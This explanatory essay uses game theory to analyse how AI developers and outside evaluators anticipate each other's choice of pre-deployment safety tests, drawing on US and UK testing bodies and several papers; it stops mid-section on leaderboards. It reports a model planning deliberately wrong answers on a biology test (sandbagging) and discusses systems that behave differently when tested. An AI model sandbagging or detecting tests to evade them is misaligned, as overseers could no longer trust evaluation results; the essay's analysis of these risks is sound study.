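# How AI developers and external evaluators anticipate each other's choice of pre-deployment safety tests

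## The developer, the evaluator and the choice of tests

Before an AI company (the developer) releases a new model, an outside body (the external evaluator) may test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The developer prepares the model with some expectation of what the tests will be, and the evaluator may choose them with some expectation of how the developer prepared. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a way to work out what each side is likely to choose.

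Suppose a developer has six weeks left before a launch. Its safety team has time to make the model refuse to help with cyberattacks or with growing dangerous pathogens, but doing both would delay the launch. A government institute will test the model first, and the developer does not know whether the institute's staff will concentrate on hacking or biology. The model will pass if the team has worked on the area they choose; otherwise, they will find the gap. If the staff have a good idea of which area the team skipped, they will test that one.

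In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its early priorities: chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, AI systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. A developer can learn the broad areas of testing from this list, but not which tests to expect.

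### What each side does, wants and sees

The developer chooses its coverage, meaning the set of hazards against which it makes the model safe, and the evaluator chooses which tests to run. In the simplest version of the game, a failed test blocks the release. Real arrangements are less strict. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and AISI thought the science was too immature for its tests to certify any system as safe. A bad result can still lead to a delay or expensive extra work, so the developer has reason to care about it even where the evaluator can't block the release.

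In simplified terms, the developer wants to release the model while spending as little as possible to get there, and the evaluator wants to keep hazardous models from reaching the public. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) contains the closest formal model to these games, with an auditor who is concerned about the total harm to society. The paper studies how such an auditor should design its audits and leaves open how actual regulators behave.

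Real developers also have motives besides saving money. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. The results can help a company make better decisions of its own about what to release. The games leave these motives out on purpose, to show what happens when the test is the only thing pushing the developer towards safety.

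The developer knows what it trained the model on and which hazards it worked on, but it may know little about the tests, while the evaluator often knows little beyond its own tests. Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into black-box (they can send the model questions and read the answers), grey-box (they can also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each word) and white-box (they can see everything and retrain the model). External evaluators often get only black-box access, along with technical information that they cannot always verify.

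External evaluators also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimated that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that a full effort with human experts trying to break the model can take several weeks. Money is short as well. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An evaluator with so little time and money has to leave some things untested, which is why its choice of tests matters.

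### What counts as a good result

Developers want different things from different tests. On a test of usefulness, such as a coding or mathematics benchmark, a developer wants a high score because it sells the product. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models this temptation. The developer chooses which of a benchmark's datasets to include in training, pays a fixed cost for each one, and decides how much effort to put into it. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), several developers spread costly investment over different capabilities in response to a single evaluation they all face. Both models fit a test on which every developer wants the highest possible score.

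On a test of dangerous capability, by contrast, a self-interested developer hopes for a low score. The evaluator uses such a test to find out whether the model *could* help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a high score may mean delay, costly safeguards or no release at all. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a transcript in which a model faced the same incentive. Claude 3.7 had read in documentation that a strong biology result would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers, then reconsidered and submitted the right ones. A company that read the same rule would have the same reason to prefer a poor result. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging.

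A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, which is good, or that the test missed an ability the model has, which is very bad. Charnock and colleagues call the second outcome a false negative, and the risk of it is one of their main arguments for giving evaluators more access.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to get around them. The developer wants a strong score, and so does the public, provided that the safeguards also withstand attacks outside the test. A developer that hardens the model only against the attacks it expects will get the score without the wider protection.

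These wishes can conflict in a single model. AISI notes that the relevant capabilities often have both good and bad uses. Programming skill, for example, raises a model's usefulness score and can also raise its cyber-danger score. What a developer must do to address a hazard also depends on the kind of test. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can assess capabilities and risks thoroughly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't improve the developer's result if the refusals are removed before testing. To get a low danger score honestly on that version, the developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is a different task and probably a more expensive one.

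### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose a smuggler must choose between two equally quick roads across a border, and a customs officer can watch only one of them. If the smuggler expects the officer on the north road, taking the south road is the smuggler's *best response*, the choice that serves a player best given what it expects the other to do. But an officer who expects the smuggler on the south road will watch that road, and the smuggler then does better on the north road, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

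Randomising solves the problem. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a probability distribution over fixed choices a mixed strategy. If the officer tosses a fair coin each morning, both roads carry the same risk, and the smuggler gains nothing by switching. If the smuggler tosses a coin too, the officer gains nothing by switching either. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that each is a best response to the other. Even a small bias would break the equilibrium. If the officer watched the north road on 60 mornings out of 100, a smuggler who knew this would always go south.

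In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. That doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and in this equilibrium half of the smuggling gets through.

The evaluator's *testing policy* is its rule for choosing tests, including the probability of each, and the *draw* is the set of tests it picks. Someone can know the policy without knowing the draw, just as a smuggler can know that the officer tosses a coin without knowing how it landed this morning.

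In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if one side chooses first. AISI designs and reviews its evaluations before a model arrives because there is so little time afterwards, but the game is still simultaneous if the developer never sees those designs. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a simultaneous game between a company that must remove the influence of certain data from a model and an auditor that decides how intensively to check. The company weighs the damage that the removal does to its model against the chance of a fine.

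In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. *Both eyes open* (2023) assumes that AI companies observe how much effort a regulator puts in before they decide how safe to be. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) treats the game as having a different structure depending on which side leads. The leader also needs a way to bind itself to its announced policy, which is called commitment. Otherwise, the follower has no reason to believe the announcement.

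The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used leader-follower games to schedule patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes these uses and proposes applying the same mathematics to spread a limited number of reviewers over areas such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. The proposal has not been trialled. Its opponent is also either someone looking for lightly watched areas to exploit or uncertainty about where the failures are, rather than a developer trying to do less safety work.

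Burnat and Davidson do put a developer in the follower's seat, and their worked example shows how a best response comes out of a calculation. An auditor receives statistics on three harms, blurred with noise to protect the people in the data, and commits to a plan for dividing its attention and the precision of the statistics among them. Each harm starts at size 1. If the developer spends effort *m* on a harm, the harm shrinks to e^(−m) and the effort costs m²/2. The auditor's plan gives each harm an observability score, η, which is high when the auditor pays attention to that harm and has a clear reading of it. For each harm the developer minimises

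η · e^(−m) + m²/2

and the minimum lies where m = η · e^(−m). In words, the developer works harder on whatever the auditor sees better.

If the auditor treats all three harms alike, η is about 0.21 for each, the developer puts about 0.18 of effort into each, and every harm falls to about 0.84. Suppose the first harm matters three times as much to society as either of the others, and the auditor shifts most of its attention and precision there. The developer follows, raising its effort on the first harm to about 0.375 and cutting its effort on each of the other two to about 0.05. The first harm falls to 0.69, while each of the other two rises to 0.95. Total harm, weighted by importance, still falls slightly, from 4.19 to 3.97, because the neglected harms matter less. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a developer's strategic response can make the auditor's results better or worse, depending on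 the particular harms and weights.

### Two hazards and one test

A smaller example makes the developer's problem easier to follow by hand. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anything.

A model has two possible hazards, A and B. Releasing the model is worth 10 to the developer. Covering each hazard costs the developer 3, whether or not the release goes ahead. The evaluator can run one free test, on either A or B. The test always finds the hazard it targets if the developer has not covered it. The evaluator then blocks the release, and the developer earns nothing from the model. Otherwise, the developer releases the model, along with any uncovered hazard that the evaluator did not test for.

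That leaves the developer with four options.

| Developer covers | Cost | Developer's payoff if the evaluator tests A | Developer's payoff if the evaluator tests B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 7 | −3 |
| B only | 3 | −3 | 7 |
| Both hazards | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The developer's best row depends on how likely it thinks each test is. The evaluator's testing policy is the probability that it tests A; otherwise it tests B. The evaluator may set that probability based on how it expects the developer to prepare, or it may follow a fixed routine regardless.

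Unlike a smuggler, the developer in this example gains nothing from leaving a hazard uncovered except the 3 it saves. The harm from a released hazard falls on other people and is not included in the table. This omission matters because a developer that bore the harm itself might cover both hazards even without an evaluator.

Several of the assumptions make the evaluator's job easier than it is in practice. Real tests miss things and cost money, and few evaluators can stop a release on their own authority. The example also doesn't let the developer fix a problem and try again, as a company might in practice. It assumes perfect, free and decisive tests so that any gap left in the developer's coverage must come from the choice of tests.

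### Who does the strategic thinking

The analysis so far treats the developer and the evaluator as the players and the model as the object being tested. Some models can now recognise tests, so this assumption needs justification, and it helps to consider three situations separately.

In the simplest case, nobody on the developer's side has evaluation in mind. The AI's properties are then unknown but fixed, and the evaluator only has to decide how much testing is worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that may be disposed to write insecure code. They start with even odds that it is, and assume that a bad assistant would insert a vulnerability on 1% of tasks, independently each time. A bad assistant would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so after 1,000 clean tests the probability that the assistant is bad is below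 1 in 20,000. They call this the naïve case for safety because it assumes the 1% rate is the same whether or not anyone is testing.

A maker who expects the test can break that assumption even if the product itself is not intelligent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched temporarily to a cleaner mode. Some smartphones speed up during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a later firmware update. Kovařík and colleagues collect these cases and observe that the impulse to deceive has so far come mostly from humans. Volkswagen's cars followed a program that people had chosen with the test in mind, long before it took place and where the tester could not watch them. In the two-hazard example, the developer also makes the strategic choice before the test, by settling which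 hazards the model covers.

The last case is a model that itself reasons about evaluation, as Claude 3.7 did with the biology questions. Even then, much of what determines its behaviour may happen before the test, where the evaluator can't inspect it. Training shaped how the model responds to tests, and a more capable system might plan its behaviour when no one is watching. An evaluator who sees the answers but not all of the reasoning is in much the same position as the emissions tester. In the game between developer and evaluator, such a model matters mostly because it can fool the developer too. A company might pay to address a hazard, watch the model pass its internal tests, and be wrong about how much safer the model had become.

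All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues argue that selection can produce behaviour that looks strategic in things that do no reasoning. For example, some weeds have evolved to resemble the crops they grow among, because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. They also describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers did not want fast-copying organisms, so they checked copying rates during test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except during those episodes.

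Selection is common in AI development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points, and experiments on the live site showed that this practice gives an advantage even when the versions are identical. The companies deliberately chose which result to publish, but they could raise their scores without making a better model or studying the test.

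The same thing could happen to coverage. Suppose twenty developers choose their safety work out of habit, without ever thinking about evaluators, and the evaluator always tests hazard A. Developers whose habits leave out A get blocked, and they go out of business or copy a competitor whose models pass. After a few rounds every surviving developer covers A, but none has been rewarded for covering B. The industry would appear to have prepared for the test even though no one planned it.

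Selection can only fit developers to tests that evaluators have already run, whereas a developer who plans ahead can prepare for a test announced yesterday. If companies change their safety work after an announcement but before anyone has failed the new test, someone who influenced that work was thinking about the evaluator.

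## Who decides which tests are run, and what developers are told

In the United States, AI companies voluntarily let the federal government test their unreleased models under agreements with CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, and, since August 2026, under a White House framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House has not published the framework, but officials have briefed several large developers on it. Those developers know more than the public about how the government will examine their models, but they probably don't know which tests it will run.

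### The agreements with the US testing centre

OpenAI and Anthropic began working with the centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major US frontier labs, although Meta is not among them.

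CAISI runs the tests, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, gives CAISI regular feedback. NIST's announcement contains no list of tests and no information about what developers learn beforehand. A developer can still guess the subjects, because CAISI has concentrated on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons under both the Biden and Trump administrations. The questions are harder to guess, because the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where CAISI could use material that most of a company's staff aren't cleared to see.

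The developer prepares the version of the model that CAISI receives, and NIST says that developers often reduce or remove its safeguards. The agreements also cover tests after release, so CAISI may still find a gap that it missed before the launch, though some harm may already have happened by then.

NIST mentions no power for CAISI to delay or block a release. The centre also lacks permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed by May 2026. A bad result from CAISI can therefore stop a release only if someone else, at the company or elsewhere in government, decides to stop it.

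The centre has also struggled to stay independent of politics. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. By November 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

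An informal reporting line makes the evaluator's motives harder to infer, though it doesn't show that the White House picks the tests. In the simple games, the evaluator wants to keep hazardous models from the public. If the people above the evaluator also want fast releases, or are quarrelling with a particular company, a developer trying to predict the tests has to consider those motives too.

### The White House framework

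President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order sets out a multi-step procedure.

1. Federal agencies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
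2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it has selected together with the government. The idea is to give operators of critical infrastructure a chance to strengthen their defences.

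The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and so earlier still than any release to the general public.

Government agencies choose the tests in this benchmarking process. Developers know the subject in advance, because the process deals only with hacking, but they know much less about what the tests contain. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

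As with other tests of dangerous capability, a developer may prefer a low score here. If its model crosses the threshold, the government asks for early access and gets a say in who receives the model first. A developer that dislikes this may also choose not to ask for an assessment.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do security work for the government and don't depend on money from the developers. (Evaluators paid by developers have incentives of their own.) Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources,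 but she thinks this is manageable because these centres already have the staff and the secure facilities.

The framework also leaves many models out. Semafor's *View* notes that people familiar with the plans told Politico the vetting would focus on US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as applying to certain models whose developers don't release the code. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download may therefore face no test under the framework.

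### Whether developers have seen the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. On the morning of August 4, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is a little surprising, since the president had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Either the earlier conversations were general or they involved other companies.

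Later that day, officials briefed a handful of invited firms and told them that the text would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings and that companies without an invitation learned nothing about the contents. Axios' sources expected only companies that take part in the process to receive the details. The White House has since said that it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. By September 10, CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review, which would be hard to do without knowing at least how the procedure works.

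So the large developers have heard what is in the framework, but it is less clear whether they have a copy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. According to the headline above the article, the big companies are reading the rules, but a preview could have been a set of slides or a conversation.

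Even a full copy of the framework might not help a developer much to predict what the NSA will ask its model to do. The order called for the framework to settle matters such as access, confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners. The benchmarking process is separate, and the order makes only that process classified.

Experience with government testing may help developers anticipate the tests more than the framework itself does. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had dealt with the government's testers for two years, could reasonably predict the tests from experience. A new company would have neither that experience nor a briefing on the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest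 labs and leaves everyone else uninformed.

Semafor's columnist takes a milder view of the secrecy, and thinks the government has little to hide so far because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, early access mainly gives the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to hide what the government learns from a model, but a weaker reason to hide the procedure, which the order had already outlined.

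### The refusal to release the documents

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked the government for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had reportedly disclosed it to private companies.

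The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the key documents. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). It claimed disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited exemptions for commercial secrets and internal deliberations.

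The government did have to supply a list describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs, nearly all of them emails, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it withheld these messages because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists.

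These messages show that officials told labs in writing how parts of the process would work. The earliest are from June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so the selection of partners began before its rules were final. The customer lists presumably came from the labs. If so, developers had a considerable say in who saw their models first. None of this proves that the labs received the seven pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the framework was still secret in early November.

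### Whether the US government can stop a release

On paper, the framework can't block anything. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. A company can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for a bad result.

Developers had reason to doubt that this was a complete account. On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. The bureau relied on its power over exports. According to Protect Democracy's lawyers, it had never before used that power to control access to a model. An undisclosed set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls on June 30.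 Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted, and OpenAI agreed without any public order.

This account comes from one side in a lawsuit and doesn't link either event to a failed test, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate would be unwise to ignore it. No company is known to have lost a release for refusing a test, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, may have overstated the case when he told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". But a test result can have serious consequences if the official who reads it works with someone who can suspend the model.

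### Britain, Europe and Illinois

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It chooses its own tests within its published priorities, but how much of the model it can examine varies with what the developer agrees to provide, and it can't block a release.

The European Union relies more on written duties. The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to doing their own tests, for models that could pose the most serious risks. They don't have to do this if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The company appoints the evaluators, so it will usually know who they are and what they specialise in. It also promises not to release a model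 whose risks are unacceptable, but it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which is too late for any model released in 2026 or 2027.

In September 2026, AI developers also made pledges about embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. Such an evaluator could watch the safety team at work, and so would have much less need to guess which hazards the team had neglected. The company could also more easily learn what the evaluator was interested in. A company can later narrow or drop its pledge, because the pledge is not a law.

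### How voluntary access gives developers a say

Even when an evaluator is free to choose its tests, the developer can largely determine which ones are run by deciding when to hand over the model. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less time than AISI thinks even quick automated tests need. A developer that offers five days leaves no time for work by human experts, so it doesn't have to ask the evaluator to exclude them. It can also predict that most of the tests will be quick and automated, and prepare for those.

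Companies can influence the timetable for everyone by lobbying. An earlier draft of the executive order, from May 2026, allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the president settled on 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. If American evaluators work at roughly AISI's pace, 14 days would allow little beyond automated tests, 30 days would allow some expert work, and 90 would have let evaluators follow up on their findings. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer fewer.

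Developers can also influence the scope of the tests by choosing which version of the model to hand over and whether the evaluator sees the model's internal workings or only its answers. An evaluator that never receives a version without safeguards will have trouble measuring what the model can do once someone bypasses the safeguards.

The executive order provides for limits on how the government uses a model and what the government discloses. CBS News reported in September that companies had no duty to publish their test results or even to reveal whether they were taking part. A company can therefore keep a bad result from customers and other evaluators, and those evaluators might have chosen different tests if they had known about it.

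Finally, a developer can refuse the test. If the developer in the two-hazard example could turn the evaluator away and release the model with neither hazard covered, it would earn the full 10, more than it can earn in any row of the table. A purely self-interested developer would therefore never agree to the test unless refusing also harmed it, for example through a loss of customers or trouble with the government.

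The penalty needed to make the developer cooperate depends on how well it can predict the test. If the developer is sure that the evaluator will test hazard A, it can cover A alone for a payoff of 7, and it will cooperate if the penalty for refusing is more than 3. If it can't tell which hazard will be tested and covers both to be safe, its payoff is only 4, and the penalty must be more than 6. The less predictable test leads to a safer model but requires twice as large a penalty.

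When testing is voluntary, an evaluator that makes its tests harder to anticipate gives developers more reason to stay away. If it tells them roughly what to expect, they are more likely to take part, but also more likely to prepare only for that. Secrecy about who takes part makes this problem worse, because customers can't punish a refusal they never hear about. The government would know, though, and after June 2026 a developer might well worry more about the government than about its customers.

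## Tests known in advance

Suppose the evaluator in the two-hazard example announces that it will test for hazard A and can't change the test later. The developer now needs only the table's column for test A, where its payoff is 7 for covering A alone and 4 for covering both hazards. So the developer covers A, passes the test and releases the model without covering hazard B.

Making the release more valuable would not lead the developer to cover B. If the release were worth 1,000 instead of 10, covering A alone would leave the developer with 997, and covering both would leave it with 994. The developer would still save 3 by ignoring B, because covering B has no effect on whether the model passes. A fine for failing the test would make the developer more careful about A but not about B. Safety work that dealt with both hazards with no more work than one requires would help, since the developer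 would then cover B without any extra reward.

Announcing a test still reduces harm, because a purely self-interested developer would cover neither hazard without one. If A would cause 80 units of harm and B would cause 20, announcing test A reduces the total from 100 to 20. Announcing test B would reduce it only to 80, so the evaluator should announce the test for the worse hazard. If the evaluator could run both tests and announced them, the developer would cover both hazards and earn 4. Hazard B remains because the evaluator can run only one test and the developer knows which one it is.

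### Questions, tasks and hazards

The developer in the example prepares by doing honest safety work on hazard A. Real developers can also prepare for a test in less useful ways, and an evaluator needs a different remedy for each.

An evaluator might test whether a model will help people grow dangerous pathogens. A developer that obtains the test questions could train the model to refuse exactly those. The evaluator would then learn almost nothing from the result about how the model answers other questions. Writing new questions solves this problem.

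A developer could instead train the model on questions of the same kind. If the test consists of single requests in English, the model may learn to refuse single requests in English and still help someone who spreads a request over a long conversation. New questions of the same kind won't reveal this weakness. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, and some evaluation platforms are also training platforms. The paper gives the example of multiple-choice medical questions, where the habit of always guessing raises a model's score but makes it worse at supporting doctors' decisions.

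Finally, the developer could make the model refuse to help with pathogens however someone asks. This is a real reduction in that hazard, but the model may still help hackers as much as before. An evaluator could therefore eliminate every form of cheating and still face the problem in the two-hazard example.

An evaluator also chooses how much to announce. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that publishing individual questions can speed up contamination, but says that publishing the procedure can make an evaluator more accountable without exposing the questions in use. An institute could announce that it will test biology, and explain how it marks the answers, without releasing any questions. That would stop developers from memorising the test, but they would still know which hazard to work on.

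### Tasks missing from a published list

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove a more general result about tests that leave something out. Their model contains a set of tasks that matter to society, and the evaluator knows only some of them. It publishes a fixed list of tasks and a rule for turning performance on them into a score. The developer then builds whichever model gets the highest score. Society's benefit from a model θ is

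u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

where f(θ) is the model's performance on task f, μ(f) is how much that task matters, and the sum runs over all the tasks, including those the evaluator doesn't know. On a safety task, performance could mean how reliably the model refuses one kind of dangerous request.

Theorem 2.3 in the paper concerns an evaluator that doesn't know every task. For any fixed published list, and any scoring rule that doesn't give all models the same score, there is a possible set of tasks and weights for which the developer builds a model worse for society than the best one available.

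The proof constructs such a case from any model that falls short of the top score, which the developer therefore won't build. It adds one task, missing from the list, on which this model performs better than any other. The model's performance on that task contributes more than twice as much to society as all the tasks known to the evaluator could together. This model is now the best one for society, but the developer still won't build it, because the missing task doesn't affect the score.

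The theorem leaves open how much harm a missing task does. Suppose the list contains only task A, on which model 1 scores 1 and model 2 scores 0.9, so the developer builds model 1. If model 1 scores 0 on the missing task B and model 2 scores 0.9, society would have been better off with model 2, which has a total score of 1.8 against 1 if the tasks matter equally. But if model 1 also scores 1 on task B, leaving B off the list does no harm.

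The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but not how common they are or how much society loses in a typical one. Truong and colleagues also say that no fixed list of tasks can give a developer an incentive to improve on tasks outside it. That is right about the incentive in their model, but a developer can still improve on those tasks by accident, when work on one hazard also reduces another. They propose drawing the tasks at random.

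### When developers can see where auditors look

Many audits have no single pass mark. The auditor examines everything, but some things more closely. In Burnat and Davidson's model of privacy-protected audits, the developer works hardest on the harms the auditor will see best. This helped slightly in their three-harm example, but they also prove it can make matters worse.

Their theorem concerns two harms of equal size, one more visible to the auditor than the other, and a developer that spends its entire safety budget. The developer would split its effort equally between the harms if it ignored the audit plan, but when it responds to the plan, it puts more effort into the more visible one. Each extra unit of effort on a harm costs more and removes less harm than the last, so the uneven split removes less harm in total for the same money.

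Suppose each harm starts at size 10, the observability scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and the developer has a budget of 1. As before, effort *m* shrinks a harm by a factor of e^(−m) and uses m²/2 of the budget. With an equal split, the developer puts an effort of 1 into reducing each harm, and both fall to about 3.7. A developer that responds to the plan puts about 1.2 into reducing the more observable harm and 0.75 into the other, which leaves harms of 3.0 and 4.7. Total harm is about 5% higher than with the equal split, and the less observable harm is now the larger one.

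Burnat and Davidson judge an audit by its "observability gap", which multiplies each remaining harm by its importance and by 1 − η, where η is the observability score. If the two harms are equally important, the gap in this example grows from 4.8 to 5.3. The theorem requires the less visible harm to count for at least as much as the other in this calculation.

The size of a harm does not by itself determine how closely an auditor should examine it. Burnat and Davidson give an example with two harms of equal size and importance, where the statistic for one becomes readable with less of the privacy budget than the statistic for the other. Dividing the budget equally is then a mistake, and the auditor can shrink the gap by moving some precision to the statistic that is harder to read.

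Burnat and Davidson also simulated an auditor who plans for the developer's response. When the harms differed in importance, the gap was 13–20% smaller with this auditor than with one who divided attention according to importance. These figures come from synthetic data in which the simulated developer responds perfectly. They leave open whether real developers respond to announced audit plans at all.

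### A safety standard that lowers safety

An announced standard can also reduce safety if it is too low and applies to only one company in a supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine. Either can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement it makes. The two share the revenue, which grows with the product's final level of safety. A regulator announces a minimum safety level that binds only the specialist.

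In their worked example, all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. If the companies also share the revenue equally, then without regulation the generalist raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the companies reached on their own. The generalist can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist has to bring safety up to the floor. The specialist pays about 0.240 to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist keeps its 0.245 without doing any safety work, and safety falls to 0.49.

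With these numbers, a floor of 0.38 does more damage, lowering final safety to 0.38. The generalist earns 0.19 by doing nothing, slightly more than the 0.1875 it would earn from its old behaviour. If the floor is below 0.375, the generalist does better by returning to its old behaviour, and safety recovers to 0.5.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor of this kind exists for any division of revenue that gives each company a share. The proof assumes that costs are quadratic and that safety is the product's only quality, although they also found the effect in simulations that included performance. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles, and with an equal split each company keeps 0.25. They would not have reached these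 levels without the rule, because the specialist would have saved money by doing less at the last moment.

The result requires two companies, because a single developer that already exceeded the floor would have no one to pass the safety work to, and the floor would change nothing. The model also does not include an evaluator choosing between tests. It is relevant to pre-deployment tests that examine only a finished product built on another company's AI model, because that company can then leave the safety work to its customer.

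### Evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide detailed evidence of how much a developer can gain from knowing a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses data on 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4.

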